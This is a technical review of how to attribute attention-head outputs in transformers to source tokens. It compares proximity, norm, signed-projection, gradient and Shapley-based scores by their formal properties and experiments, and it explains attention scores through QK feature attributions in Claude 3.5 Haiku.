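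The same thing happens along any axis. Where the sum has an entry of 2, a contribution of 1 scores 1, a contribution of 2 scores 2, a contribution of 3 scores only 1, and a contribution of 4 scores 0. A vector that points in the same direction as the sum but is twice as long therefore scores zero. If (2, 2) is the sum of (4, 4) and (−2, −2), removing (4, 4) leaves (−2, −2), which is as long as the original sum. Removing (−2, −2) makes the sum longer, so it scores zero too. The scores then total zero, so the shares are undefined.

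This overshoot can occur only if some entries of a contribution are larger in size than the corresponding entries of the sum, which happens only when contributions partly cancel. If all of a contribution's entries are smaller in size than the sum's, the calculation is simpler. The size of each entry counts as positive if the entry has the same sign as the sum's entry and as negative if it doesn't, and the score is the total, or zero if the total is negative.

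Adding the heads before scoring, as in ALTI, gives A 3 points and B 1 in the example, or 75% and 25%. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita) adopts the proximity score but scores each head before adding, which gives A and B 50% each. Scoring heads separately shows which head carried the information, but in this case it hides how much A supplied overall.

### How ALTI performed

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on three models that fill in blanks: BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and RoBERTa. They used four datasets. Three were for classifying text as positive or negative: short film-review sentences from SST-2, longer film reviews from IMDB, and business reviews from Yelp. The fourth was for predicting whether a hidden verb in a Wikipedia sentence was singular or plural. ALTI multiplies the score matrices of all the layers together to get one score for each input word.

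Two measures test a ranking of the input words by deleting some of them. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted answer's probability falls when the top-ranked words are deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the top-ranked words are kept, so lower is better. Both are averaged over several cutoffs, up to half of the words.

ALTI outperformed integrated gradients, the strongest gradient-based method, by an average of 58% on comprehensiveness and 38% on sufficiency. On IMDB with BERT, for example, ALTI scored 0.308 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.214 for integrated gradients, and 0.031 on sufficiency (where lower is better), compared with 0.060.

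Another of their experiments says more about the scoring rule, because it kept the multiplication across layers and changed only the score. These are the results for BERT:

| Dataset | Measure | Euclidean norm | Proximity with Euclidean distance | Proximity with L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Comprehensiveness | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| SST-2 | Sufficiency | 0.180 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
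| IMDB | Comprehensiveness | 0.148 | 0.286 | 0.308 |
| IMDB | Sufficiency | 0.115 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Yelp | Comprehensiveness | 0.082 | 0.212 | 0.221 |
| Yelp | Sufficiency | 0.057 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Verb agreement | Comprehensiveness | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.372 |
| Verb agreement | Sufficiency | 0.152 | 0.088 | 0.088 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing length with proximity. Switching from Euclidean to L1 distance made little difference in BERT but more in RoBERTa, where comprehensiveness on IMDB rose from 0.203 to 0.266. So the objection about direction seems more important than the one about outliers, at least for BERT. But the proximity score also sets many small or opposing contributions to zero, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from that.

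These results also don't show that proximity works well within a single layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports that ALTI's single-layer scores were poor at picking out the deciding words in the grammar sentences.

### Signed projection

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, score each vector by how far it extends along the direction of the sum:

$$\frac{c\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert_2^2} = a\,\frac{\lVert t\rVert_2}{\lVert y\rVert_2}\,\cos(t, y)$$

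The right-hand side separates three factors: how much attention the source received, how long its transformed vector is relative to the sum, and how closely the directions of the vector and the sum agree. The score is positive when the vector reinforces the sum and negative when it opposes the sum. The scores always add up to one. Mickus and colleagues used the same calculation for their four-term split of BERT, and here it is applied to single tokens and heads.

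In the example, the dot products with (2, 2) are 6, 0 and 2. Dividing them by the squared length of the sum, which is 8, gives scores of 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Unlike the proximity score, the projection doesn't penalize (3, 0) for overshooting, so this vector gets three times the credit of (0, 1). Both rules give (−1, 1) a score of zero because its two entries offset each other along the direction of the sum. But removing this vector would change the total to (3, 1), so a zero score doesn't mean that it had no effect.

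The score also depends on whether a contribution is measured against the output of a single head or the output of all heads together. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define both versions. In the example, head 2's own output is (−1, 1), all of it from A. A's contribution through head 2 scores 1 when measured against this output, but 0 when measured against the output of both heads.

They compared the projection with attention weights and Euclidean norms in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, LLaMA 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. For every head, they ranked the source tokens by average score, replaced the transformed vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens with zeros, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting school maths problems and educational web pages. The projection was best at every removal rate, both at finding the tokens that mattered and at finding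 those the model could do without. Euclidean norms came second and attention weights last.

Two details limit what we can conclude from this about signed scores. The ranking used the absolute value of the projection, so strongly opposing tokens counted as important. The main comparison also left sink tokens in place, because deleting them does so much damage that it would have hidden the other differences.

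The sign matters more in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's account of attention sinks. They argue that sinks actively suppress information, because their vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens. Even a short vector could do this. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.2, and the other tokens share a weight of 0.2 and have vectors of length 1 that point in exactly the opposite direction. The sink would cancel 0.16 of the other tokens' total contribution of 0.20, leaving an output of length 0.04. However, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* reports only slightly negative cosines between the value vectors of sinks and other tokens, so cancellation on this scale is probably uncommon.

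The projection has a practical weakness when the output is close to zero. With the same numbers, the other tokens would score 0.20 / 0.04 = 5 and the sink −4. These scores add up to one, but neither is a share in the ordinary sense, and their magnitudes grow without limit as the output approaches zero. The projection also remains sensitive to outliers, because an entry that is large in both vectors dominates their dot product.

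### The plain L1 norm in larger models

Kervadec and colleagues, however, found that a score does not always need to take direction into account. They used different scores to choose which connections to keep in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, then compared the resulting predictions with those of the full model. For the same number of connections, the L1 norm did as well as or better than the Euclidean norm, a proximity score and cosine similarity. Overall, scores based on length did better than those based on alignment.

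Their proximity score handled negative values differently from ALTI's. ALTI sets them to zero, but they added the size of the lowest score at a destination to every score there. Suppose the norm of the sum would fall by 1 without the first of three vectors, stay the same without the second, and rise by 3 without the third. ALTI's rule scores the vectors 1, 0 and 0. The shifted version scores them 4, 3 and 0, so a vector that wrote nothing could get 43% of the credit. Their cosine score has a similar problem, since it ignores length and gives every vector at a right angle to the sum a score of 0.5 before normalization.

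The comparison is therefore good evidence for the L1 norm over the Euclidean norm, but weaker evidence against using direction, because it doesn't include the signed projection and Cunningham and Muça Cirone didn't test the L1 norm. The two experiments also removed different things. Kervadec and colleagues deleted individual connections, including feed-forward and residual ones, while Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed everything a head copied from a given token.

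## Mathematical properties that a contribution score needs

Experiments have not settled which scoring rule is best, but some differences between the rules can be proved from their formulas. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of ways to divide a prediction among input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend comparing methods by properties that can be proved, because a proof holds for every model and dataset.

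Seven properties matter for contribution vectors. Below, $s(c, y)$ is the score of a contribution $c$ to a sum $y$, and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are all the contributions to that sum.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to a quantity that depends only on the sum | $\sum_k s(c_k, y) = Q(y)$ |
| Additivity under grouping | A merged contribution scores as much as its parts together | $s(c+c', y) = s(c, y) + s(c', y)$ |
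| Sign | A vector that points against the sum scores below zero | $c\cdot y < 0 \Rightarrow s(c, y) < 0$ |
| Non-negativity | No score is below zero | $s(c, y) \ge 0$ |
| Order preservation | If removing $c$ changes a chosen output by more than removing $c'$ does, $c$ has the larger score in size | $\lvert\Delta(c)\rvert > \lvert\Delta(c')\rvert \Leftrightarrow \lvert s(c,y)\rvert > \lvert s(c',y)\rvert$ |
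| Basis independence | Rotating or reflecting the coordinate axes leaves the score unchanged | $s(cR, yR) = s(c, y)$ |
| Zero for zero | A connection that writes nothing scores nothing | $s(0, y) = 0$ |

The comparison of the six rules on order preservation uses the length of the sum along its own direction as the output, which favours the projection by definition.

| Rule | Complete | Additive | Signed | Non-negative | Keeps order | Basis-independent | Zero for zero |
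|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | No | Undefined | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Weight times value norm | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Almost always |
| Euclidean norm | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| L1 norm | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Proximity score | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Signed projection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

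Attention weights add up to one in each head, but this total accounts for the head's attention rather than the vector it writes. Additivity is undefined for attention weights because a vector merged from two heads has no attention weight of its own. The value norm gives a positive score to a zero contribution only in the rare case where the output matrix maps a nonzero value vector to zero.

### Completeness and mere shares

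Completeness lets us read a score as a portion of a total. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the general point that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution score.

One can also make non-negative scores add up to one by dividing each by their total, as Ferrando and colleagues do in ALTI and Ferrando and Voita do in *Information Flow Routes*. This doesn't establish completeness, because any positive numbers would add up to one after the same division.

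The projection also involves a division, but by the squared length of the sum, which doesn't depend on how the sum was split. Mickus and colleagues give the short proof that the scores then add up to one:

$$\sum_k \frac{c_k\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\big(\sum_k c_k\big)\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert_2^2} = \frac{y\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert_2^2} = 1$$

In the two-dimensional example, (3, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1) add up to (2, 2). Adding two more contributions, (5, 0) and (−5, 0), leaves the sum unchanged because they cancel. But the share of (3, 0) by Euclidean norm falls from 0.55 to 0.19, because the total of the lengths has grown. Its projection score is still 0.75, and the new vectors score 1.25 and −1.25.

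The proof requires a score for every term in the sum. If $y$ includes the residual vector or a bias, the scores of the source tokens alone won't generally add up to one.

### Additivity and non-negativity exclude each other

Suppose a score is linear in the contribution vector while $y$ stays fixed. For any vector $c$,

$$s(c, y) + s(-c, y) = s(0, y) = 0$$

If neither term can be negative, both must be zero, and since $c$ could be any vector, the score is zero everywhere.

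The case is plausible because the three contributions $c$, $-c$ and $y$ add up to $y$. A score could both stay at or above zero and add up over heads or tokens only if opposing contributions never occurred, but attention heads often write vectors that partly cancel. Anyone designing a score therefore has to choose between these two properties.

Every linear score is the dot product of a contribution with some vector $w$. The projection uses $w = y/\lVert y\rVert_2^2$. If each entry of $w$ is instead 1 or −1, matching the sign of the same entry of $y$, the scores add up to the L1 norm of $y$. The proximity score equals this sign-based score whenever the contribution doesn't overshoot $y$ in any entry and the sign-based score isn't negative.

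Basis independence rules out the second option and every other one except the projection. Reflecting all directions perpendicular to $y$ leaves the sum $y$ unchanged, so $w$ must stay the same too. But the reflection would flip any part of $w$ perpendicular to $y$, so $w$ has no such part and must be a multiple of $y$. Since the scores must add up to one, the multiple is $1/\lVert y\rVert_2^2$.

This argument applies only to scores computed from $c$ and $y$ alone. Later layers may read the sum along a quite different direction, and a score that accounts for this would use a different $w$.

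Linearity also has a drawback, because every vector at a right angle to $w$ scores zero, however long it is. In a residual stream with 768 entries, there are 767 independent directions in which a contribution can be large and still score zero. The vector (−1, 1) in the example is one such vector. A norm is zero only for the zero vector, which may be one reason the L1 norm did well when Kervadec and colleagues used it to decide which connections to delete.

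Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how closely two simpler products track the projection in LLaMA-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, attention weight times relative vector length explained 58% of the variance in projection scores, and attention weight times the cosine with the sum explained 83%. For the first token, usually an attention sink, the figures were 16% and 61%. Direction therefore accounts for much of the difference between the projection and norm-based scores. These figures don't show which score better predicts the model's behaviour, because they measure only agreement with the projection.

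### What clipping costs

The proximity score replaces negative values with zero. Suppose three contributions along a single axis are 2, 2 and −1, so that the sum is 3. Removing either 2 lowers the sum by 2, and removing the −1 raises it by 1. Before clipping, the scores are therefore 2, 2 and −1, which add up to 3, the L1 norm of the sum. After clipping, they are 2, 2 and 0, which add up to 4. Dividing by 4 gives shares of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, which add up to 1, so the mismatch between 4 and 3 is no longer visible.

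The shares are also not additive. If we merge the −1 with one of the 2s, the contributions become 2 and 1, with shares of 0.67 and 0.33. Adding the earlier shares gives 0.50 each.

The most practical problem is that the −1 now has the same score as a connection that writes nothing. A method that deletes the lowest-scoring connections would delete the −1 among the first, which would raise the sum from 3 to 4.

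Other ways of removing negative scores also have drawbacks. Absolute values keep strong opposing contributions visible, but the scores are no longer additive. Shifting all scores upwards, as Kervadec and colleagues did, preserves the ranking but gives a positive score to connections that contribute nothing. It seems best to keep the signed scores and take absolute values only when ranking, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did.

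### Scoring heads separately or together

In the example, token A contributes (3, 0) through head 1 and (−1, 1) through head 2, and token B contributes (0, 1) through head 1. We can measure how much each token supplied by scoring the heads separately and adding the scores, or by adding each token's vectors across heads and scoring the sum.

| Rule | Heads scored separately: A | B | Vectors added first: A | B |
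|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| L1 norm | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Proximity score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Signed projection | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

*Information Flow Routes* scores each head separately, so A's proximity scores of 1 and 0 add up to only 1, the same as B's score. ALTI first adds A's vectors, (3, 0) and (−1, 1), to get (2, 1). Subtracting this from (2, 2) leaves (0, 1), so the L1 norm falls from 4 to 1 and A scores 3. A scores higher under ALTI because the −1 from head 2 cancels the overshoot of (3, 0) along the first axis. Separate scoring penalizes the overshoot without counting this correction.

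With the projection, A's vectors score 0.75 and 0 separately, and (2, 1) also scores 0.75. With a norm, merging can lower a token's raw score but never raise it, because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths.

If a rule isn't additive, A's contribution is undefined until someone specifies the grouping. The choice of grouping can also affect which connections are kept. Ferrando and Voita discard low-scoring heads before adding up the rest, so a token that sends a little information through each of many heads could have all of it discarded. They noticed no significant difference from this step in their experiments.

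### Changing the coordinates

Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no built-in axes. Rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change what the model computes.

If we rotate the example by 45 degrees so that the sum lies along the first axis, the sum changes from (2, 2) to (2.83, 0). The two contributions from A become (2.12, −2.12) and (0, 1.41), and the one from B becomes (0.71, 0.71). Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the Euclidean norm and the projection give the same scores as before. The L1 shares change from 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20.

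Changing only the axes reduces all three proximity scores to zero, so there are no shares to compute. Removing A's first vector leaves (0.71, 2.12), and removing B's leaves (2.12, −0.71). Both have an L1 norm of 2.83, the same as the sum's. Removing A's second vector increases the norm.

The L1 norm's protection against unusually large entries depends on the choice of axes, so a scoring rule can't both have that protection and be independent of the axes.

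The value norm has a different weakness. If we double a head's value matrix and halve its block of the output matrix, the head writes the same vectors, but its value norms double. In the example, doing this to head 2 would raise the share of (−1, 1) from 0.20 to 0.33. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* lists a requirement called implementation invariance, which says that attributions may depend only on the function a model computes, not on how the model is built. No score for individual heads can fully meet this requirement, because heads are part of how the model is built. But a score shouldn't change when every contribution vector stays the same.

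### Order preservation, integrated gradients and conductance

For choosing which connections to keep, the ranking matters more than the numbers. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define when a ranking is right for an output that is a sum of separate branches:

$$F(x) = \sum_b f_b(y_b), \qquad y_b = g_b(x)$$

Here $y_b$ is the activation on branch $b$. The input moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$, for instance from "The books on the table" to "The book on the table", and $\Delta f_b$ is the resulting change in what branch $b$ adds to the output. Activation patching would measure the same change, by holding $y_b$ at its old value while the other branches move. A score $I$ has additive order preservation if, for any two branches,

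$$\lvert\Delta f_1\rvert > \lvert\Delta f_2\rvert \iff \lvert I(y_1)\rvert > \lvert I(y_2)\rvert$$

Wu and colleagues test two scores based on gradients. The older one is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to score input features. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as an all-zero embedding, to the actual input $x$. The score of feature $i$ is the distance the feature moved times the average gradient along the way:

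$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path because the gradient at the end point alone can mislead. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a network that doubles its input and caps the result at 1. For an input of 1, the gradient there is zero, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives the input a score of 1.

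The scores are complete, since they add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, but they depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $F = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature 0.5, whereas a baseline of (1, 0) gives all the credit to $x_2$. Both pairs add up to 1, but they measure changes from different starting points.

To score an activation $a$ inside the model, one can use the same recipe or a variant that Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, called conductance. With $M$ as the output measure,

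$$I_{\mathrm{IG}}(a) = \big[a(x_1) - a(x_0)\big]\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,d\alpha, \qquad I_{\mathrm{Cond}}(a) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. Conductance multiplies the gradient by the change at each step and then adds up the products. The two agree for input features, because each feature changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Activations inside a network change at varying rates, so the two methods can give them different scores.

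Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has additive order preservation and integrated gradients doesn't. The proof for conductance is brief. In a sum of separate branches, the gradient with respect to $y_b$ involves only $f_b$, so integrating it along the path of $y_b$ gives

$$I_{\mathrm{Cond}}(y_b) = \int \nabla f_b\cdot dy_b = f_b(\text{end}) - f_b(\text{start}) = \Delta f_b$$

Conductance thus recovers the patching effect itself, and the correct order follows.

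For integrated gradients, one counterexample is enough. This is theirs, with the numbers multiplied by three to avoid fractions:

| Part of the path | Movement of branch 1 | Gradient for branch 1 | Movement of branch 2 | Gradient for branch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle third | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Branch 1 changes the output by 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and branch 2 changes it by 3. Conductance gives exactly these scores. Integrated gradients multiplies branch 1's total movement by its average gradient, for a score of 5 × 2/3 = 3.33, and gives branch 2 a score of 3. The weaker branch scores higher because most of its movement had no effect on the output. The scores add up to 6.33 although the output changed by 5, so integrated gradients is no longer complete when applied inside the model. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that conductance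 is complete for every layer.

The theorem is limited to branches that meet only in a final sum, whereas most contributions in a transformer also pass through later layers, where they interact. Wu and colleagues argue that sums are still informative because the first-order approximation of any function is a sum, but this approximation is accurate only for small changes. Order preservation is also a weak requirement, since squared conductance would satisfy it too.

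Scores without these guarantees can still perform well in practice. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time from an image classifier and compared the effects with several scores. The effects had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with the final gradient times the activation. They regard the higher correlation as partly an artefact, because removing a single filter resembles taking a gradient. In language models, Wu and colleagues found that conductance selected more stable sets of connections than integrated gradients did, but not consistently more faithful ones.

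Under the same definition, a score that ignores the model's output cannot rank contributions correctly for every output. If the output is the dot product of the sum with a direction $w$, removing a contribution $c$ changes it by $-w\cdot c$. Of the contributions (−1, 1) and (0, 1), only the first has an effect when removed if $w = (1, 0)$, and only the second does if $w = (1, 1)$.

### Shapley values

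Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s: how to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. A payoff function $v(S)$ gives the amount that each group of players $S$ could achieve alone. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one division always meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to the payoff of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
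- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the shares in each.

To calculate a player's Shapley value, let the players arrive one by one, note how much the payoff rises when this player arrives, and average over all $n!$ possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{earlier players and } i) - v(\text{earlier players})\big]$$

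In the example, let the three nonzero contribution vectors be the players and the L1 norm of their sum so far be the payoff. Across the six possible orders, adding (3, 0) raises the norm by 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The other two vectors get 1 each, and the three values add up to 4, the norm of the full sum. The proximity score gives (−1, 1) a score of 0 because it uses only the orders in which a vector is added last.

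If the payoff is instead the length along the direction of (2, 2), each vector adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the vectors are added. Its Shapley value as a share of the total then equals its projection score of 0.75, 0 or 0.25. The four conditions determine a unique division for each game, but not which payoff should define the game.

Shapley's additivity does not mean that a merged player's score equals the sum of its members' separate scores. If three players earn 1 only when all are present, each gets 1/3. If two of them merge, the merged player gets 1/2, although the two had 2/3 between them before. An exact calculation also needs the payoff of every possible group, which, according to Sarpong and Commey, is generally infeasible beyond about 20 players.

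*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that raw attention weights are not Shapley values for any cooperative game. Shapley values must add up to the payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. Each token that attends to others gives out weights that sum to one, so each such token would raise the payoff by one. These tokens would therefore all have the same Shapley value, even though they receive different amounts of attention.

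They conclude that attention flow, by contrast, does give Shapley values. Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow the network can carry. In their game, the players are tokens in the same layer, and a group's payoff is the flow that passes through its members. They compute the flow once for the whole network and keep it fixed, so blocking one token removes only that token's flow. A token therefore adds the same amount whichever group it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value.

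Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) object in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further on. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a node that can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone can deliver 0.5, and both together can deliver no more, so what one adds depends on whether the other is present. If the payoff for each group of tokens is the largest flow it could achieve, each token has a Shapley value of 0.25. A single flow calculation may send everything through one token and score the two tokens 0.5 and 0, which violates symmetry.

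Metzger and colleagues repair the result by calculating a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each token then gets 0.5, although the network can't carry a total flow of 1. They call the link to Shapley values trivial, and it is, because any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. The 2021 result holds for a game of this kind, where the flows are fixed in advance.

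In both versions, the payoff is an amount of attention flow, which doesn't depend on the transformed vectors, the feed-forward blocks or the predicted token. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that it doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct, and suggest that it reflects the model's confidence. But an attention sink with a transformed vector of zero can carry a large flow and add nothing to the output. The null-player condition does little to prevent this, because softmax weights are positive and a visible token almost never has a flow of exactly zero.

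Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, account for the model's output by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They build several payoff functions from these products and describe the resulting games as proxy games, whose Shapley values are only as faithful to the model as the proxy is. They set negative gradients to zero, so attention that lowers the logit doesn't count in any of these games.

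## Explaining why a head attends to a token

In one test prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, the narrator recalls enjoying visits to Aunt Sally. The prompt ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues it with "Sally". When Anthropic's researchers first traced this prediction, they froze the attention weights and found a strong direct connection from the token "Sally" to the output "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, consider this explanation useless because it shows that the model copied "Sally" through heads that attended to "Sally", but not why some heads attended to that word rather than another.

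Every contribution score takes the attention weights as given, so it can't show why a head attends to a token. Explaining that requires decomposing the attention scores from which those weights are computed.

### Splitting the attention score

The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both are linear in the vectors that enter the head. Writing them out gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = x_i M x_j^{\top}, \qquad M = \frac{W_Q W_K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

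The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the destination's vector $x_i$ when the source's vector $x_j$ stays fixed, and the other way round. If $x_i$ is a sum of parts $u_m$ and $x_j$ is a sum of parts $v_n$, the score is therefore a sum over all pairs of parts:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n u_m M v_n^{\top}$$

Suppose that the second "Aunt" has the vector (1, 2), made up of (1, 0) for "a name comes next" and (0, 2) for "this word is Aunt". "Sally" has the vector (1, 1), made up of (1, 0) for "a name" and (0, 1) for "an aunt's name". Let $M$ have the rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.25, 1). The four pairs then contribute as follows:

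| Part of "Aunt" | With "a name" | With "an aunt's name" |
|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "This word is Aunt" | −0.5 | 2 |

They add up to 3, the same score that multiplying the whole vectors gives. Two thirds of that score comes from the match between "this word is Aunt" and "an aunt's name".

Biases add their own terms, and the normalization scale must be held fixed, as when splitting a layer's output. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The matrix $M$ then depends on the distance between the two tokens, so part of the score reflects position rather than anything stored in the residual stream.

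### QK attributions and head loadings

The formula works for any parts, so the explanation is only as readable as the parts are. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild a residual-stream vector from a few directions, called features, out of a very large set. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active. At token $i$,

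$$x_i = \sum_m f_{i,m}\, r_m + b + e_i$$

where $r_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $f_{i,m}$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant, and $e_i$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The QK attribution (QK for query and key) of feature $m$ at the destination and feature $n$ at the source is

$$\mathrm{QK}_{ij}(m, n) = f_{i,m}\, f_{j,n}\; r_m M r_n^{\top}$$

These attributions, together with the terms that involve $b$ and the errors, add up to the attention score. With 50 active features on each side, there are 2,500 attributions, so one sorts them by size and reads the largest. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* uses a mask to keep only a sparse set of feature pairs, on the view that most pairs only add noise to the scores.

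A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and most of them have nothing to do with a given prediction. To find the relevant ones, Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings. Take a feature $s$ at the source token and a feature $t$ at the destination in the next layer. The loading of head $h$ on the connection between them is

$$\mathrm{load}_h(s, t) = a_{ij}^h\; f_{j,s}\, f_{i,t}\; (r_s W_{OV}^h)\cdot r_t$$

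The head loading is the part of the head's contribution vector that comes from feature $s$, measured along the direction of $t$ and scaled by how active $t$ is. It identifies which heads copied the information, and the QK attributions explain why those heads attended where they did.

The formula applies only when the two features are in adjacent layers. Anthropic's earlier graphs linked features many layers apart, with too many routes between them to list. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through one of the 12 heads or bypass them all at each layer. Across 10 layers, there are 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, possible routes, even before counting the different tokens the information could pass through. With features at every layer, each connection crosses only one attention block, and its loading is a sum over that layer's heads.

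Kamath and colleagues also tried placing features only on the outputs of the blocks, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer and dominated the results. But with the placement they chose instead, influence through the feed-forward blocks is no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for inputs very close to the original prompt.

### Tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one interaction in the copying heads raised the attention score of any name, and another raised the score of names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested the second by scaling the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only in the computation of attention scores, which left the content available for copying unchanged. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but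 fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the other heads' attention, so later heads had probably been compensating.

"Sally" can only hold the information that it is an aunt's name if earlier heads moved that information there from the first "Aunt". The attention scores of those heads came mostly from "first name" features at the destination and "title preceding name" features at the source, which are active on words like "Mr." and "Aunt".

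Several feature interactions can also contribute to attention at once. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". In this example, "Mary" features at the destination interacted with "token after Mary" features at the source, and "name of aunt/uncle" features interacted with each other. Interactions between these two groups of features were weak. The query-side constant term also interacted with general name features, which suggests that these heads attend more to names whatever the context.

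The model completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The attention scores came partly from "opposite" features at the destination token and "adjective" features at the source token. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the heads that carried the letter "B" had high scores for tokens with "correct answer" features. Kamath and colleagues could steer the model's answer by weakening these features on the tokens of option B and adding them to those of A or C. They couldn't trace how the model had computed that 1945 was correct, because error terms obscured the inputs that came from other tokens.

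The clearest case for explaining attention is a yes-or-no question about a banana's colour, with "yellow" in one prompt and "red" in the other. Similar features on "banana" fed into the answer in both prompts, and a graph with frozen attention did not show why one led to "Yes" and the other to "No". The prompts differed in which heads carried those features, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour was right and another group when it was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both groups moved the attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer to "No".

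These labels describe what a head did on one prompt. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) examined the multiple-choice head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the strongest-attention examples they viewed. The head seems to have the broader job of copying whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Another head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its QK attributions for single examples seemed to apply to any year from 1000 to 1999, but the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

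Attributions can still reveal causes of attention that aren't visible in the text. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The feature pair with the highest attribution was an "Ivory Coast" feature at the destination and a "Zambian" feature at the source, which an earlier head had written onto the "a". The head apparently attends between places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

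### Why a score does not explain a weight

Because of the softmax, each attention weight depends on the scores of all sources, so even a complete decomposition of one score doesn't explain the weight. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method.

Suppose the head in the toy example can attend to "Sally" and two other sources, "Tom" and "sad". "Tom" has only the "a name" part, which gives it a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and "sad" has a score of 0. The attention weights are then 0.883 for "Sally", 0.073 for "Tom" and 0.044 for "sad". If a second aunt, "Jane", is added and also scores 3, the weight of "Sally" drops to 0.469, although its score and the four terms behind it have not changed. A large term can also have no effect on the weights. For example, an interaction that added 5 to every source's score would leave every weight unchanged, as a key bias does.

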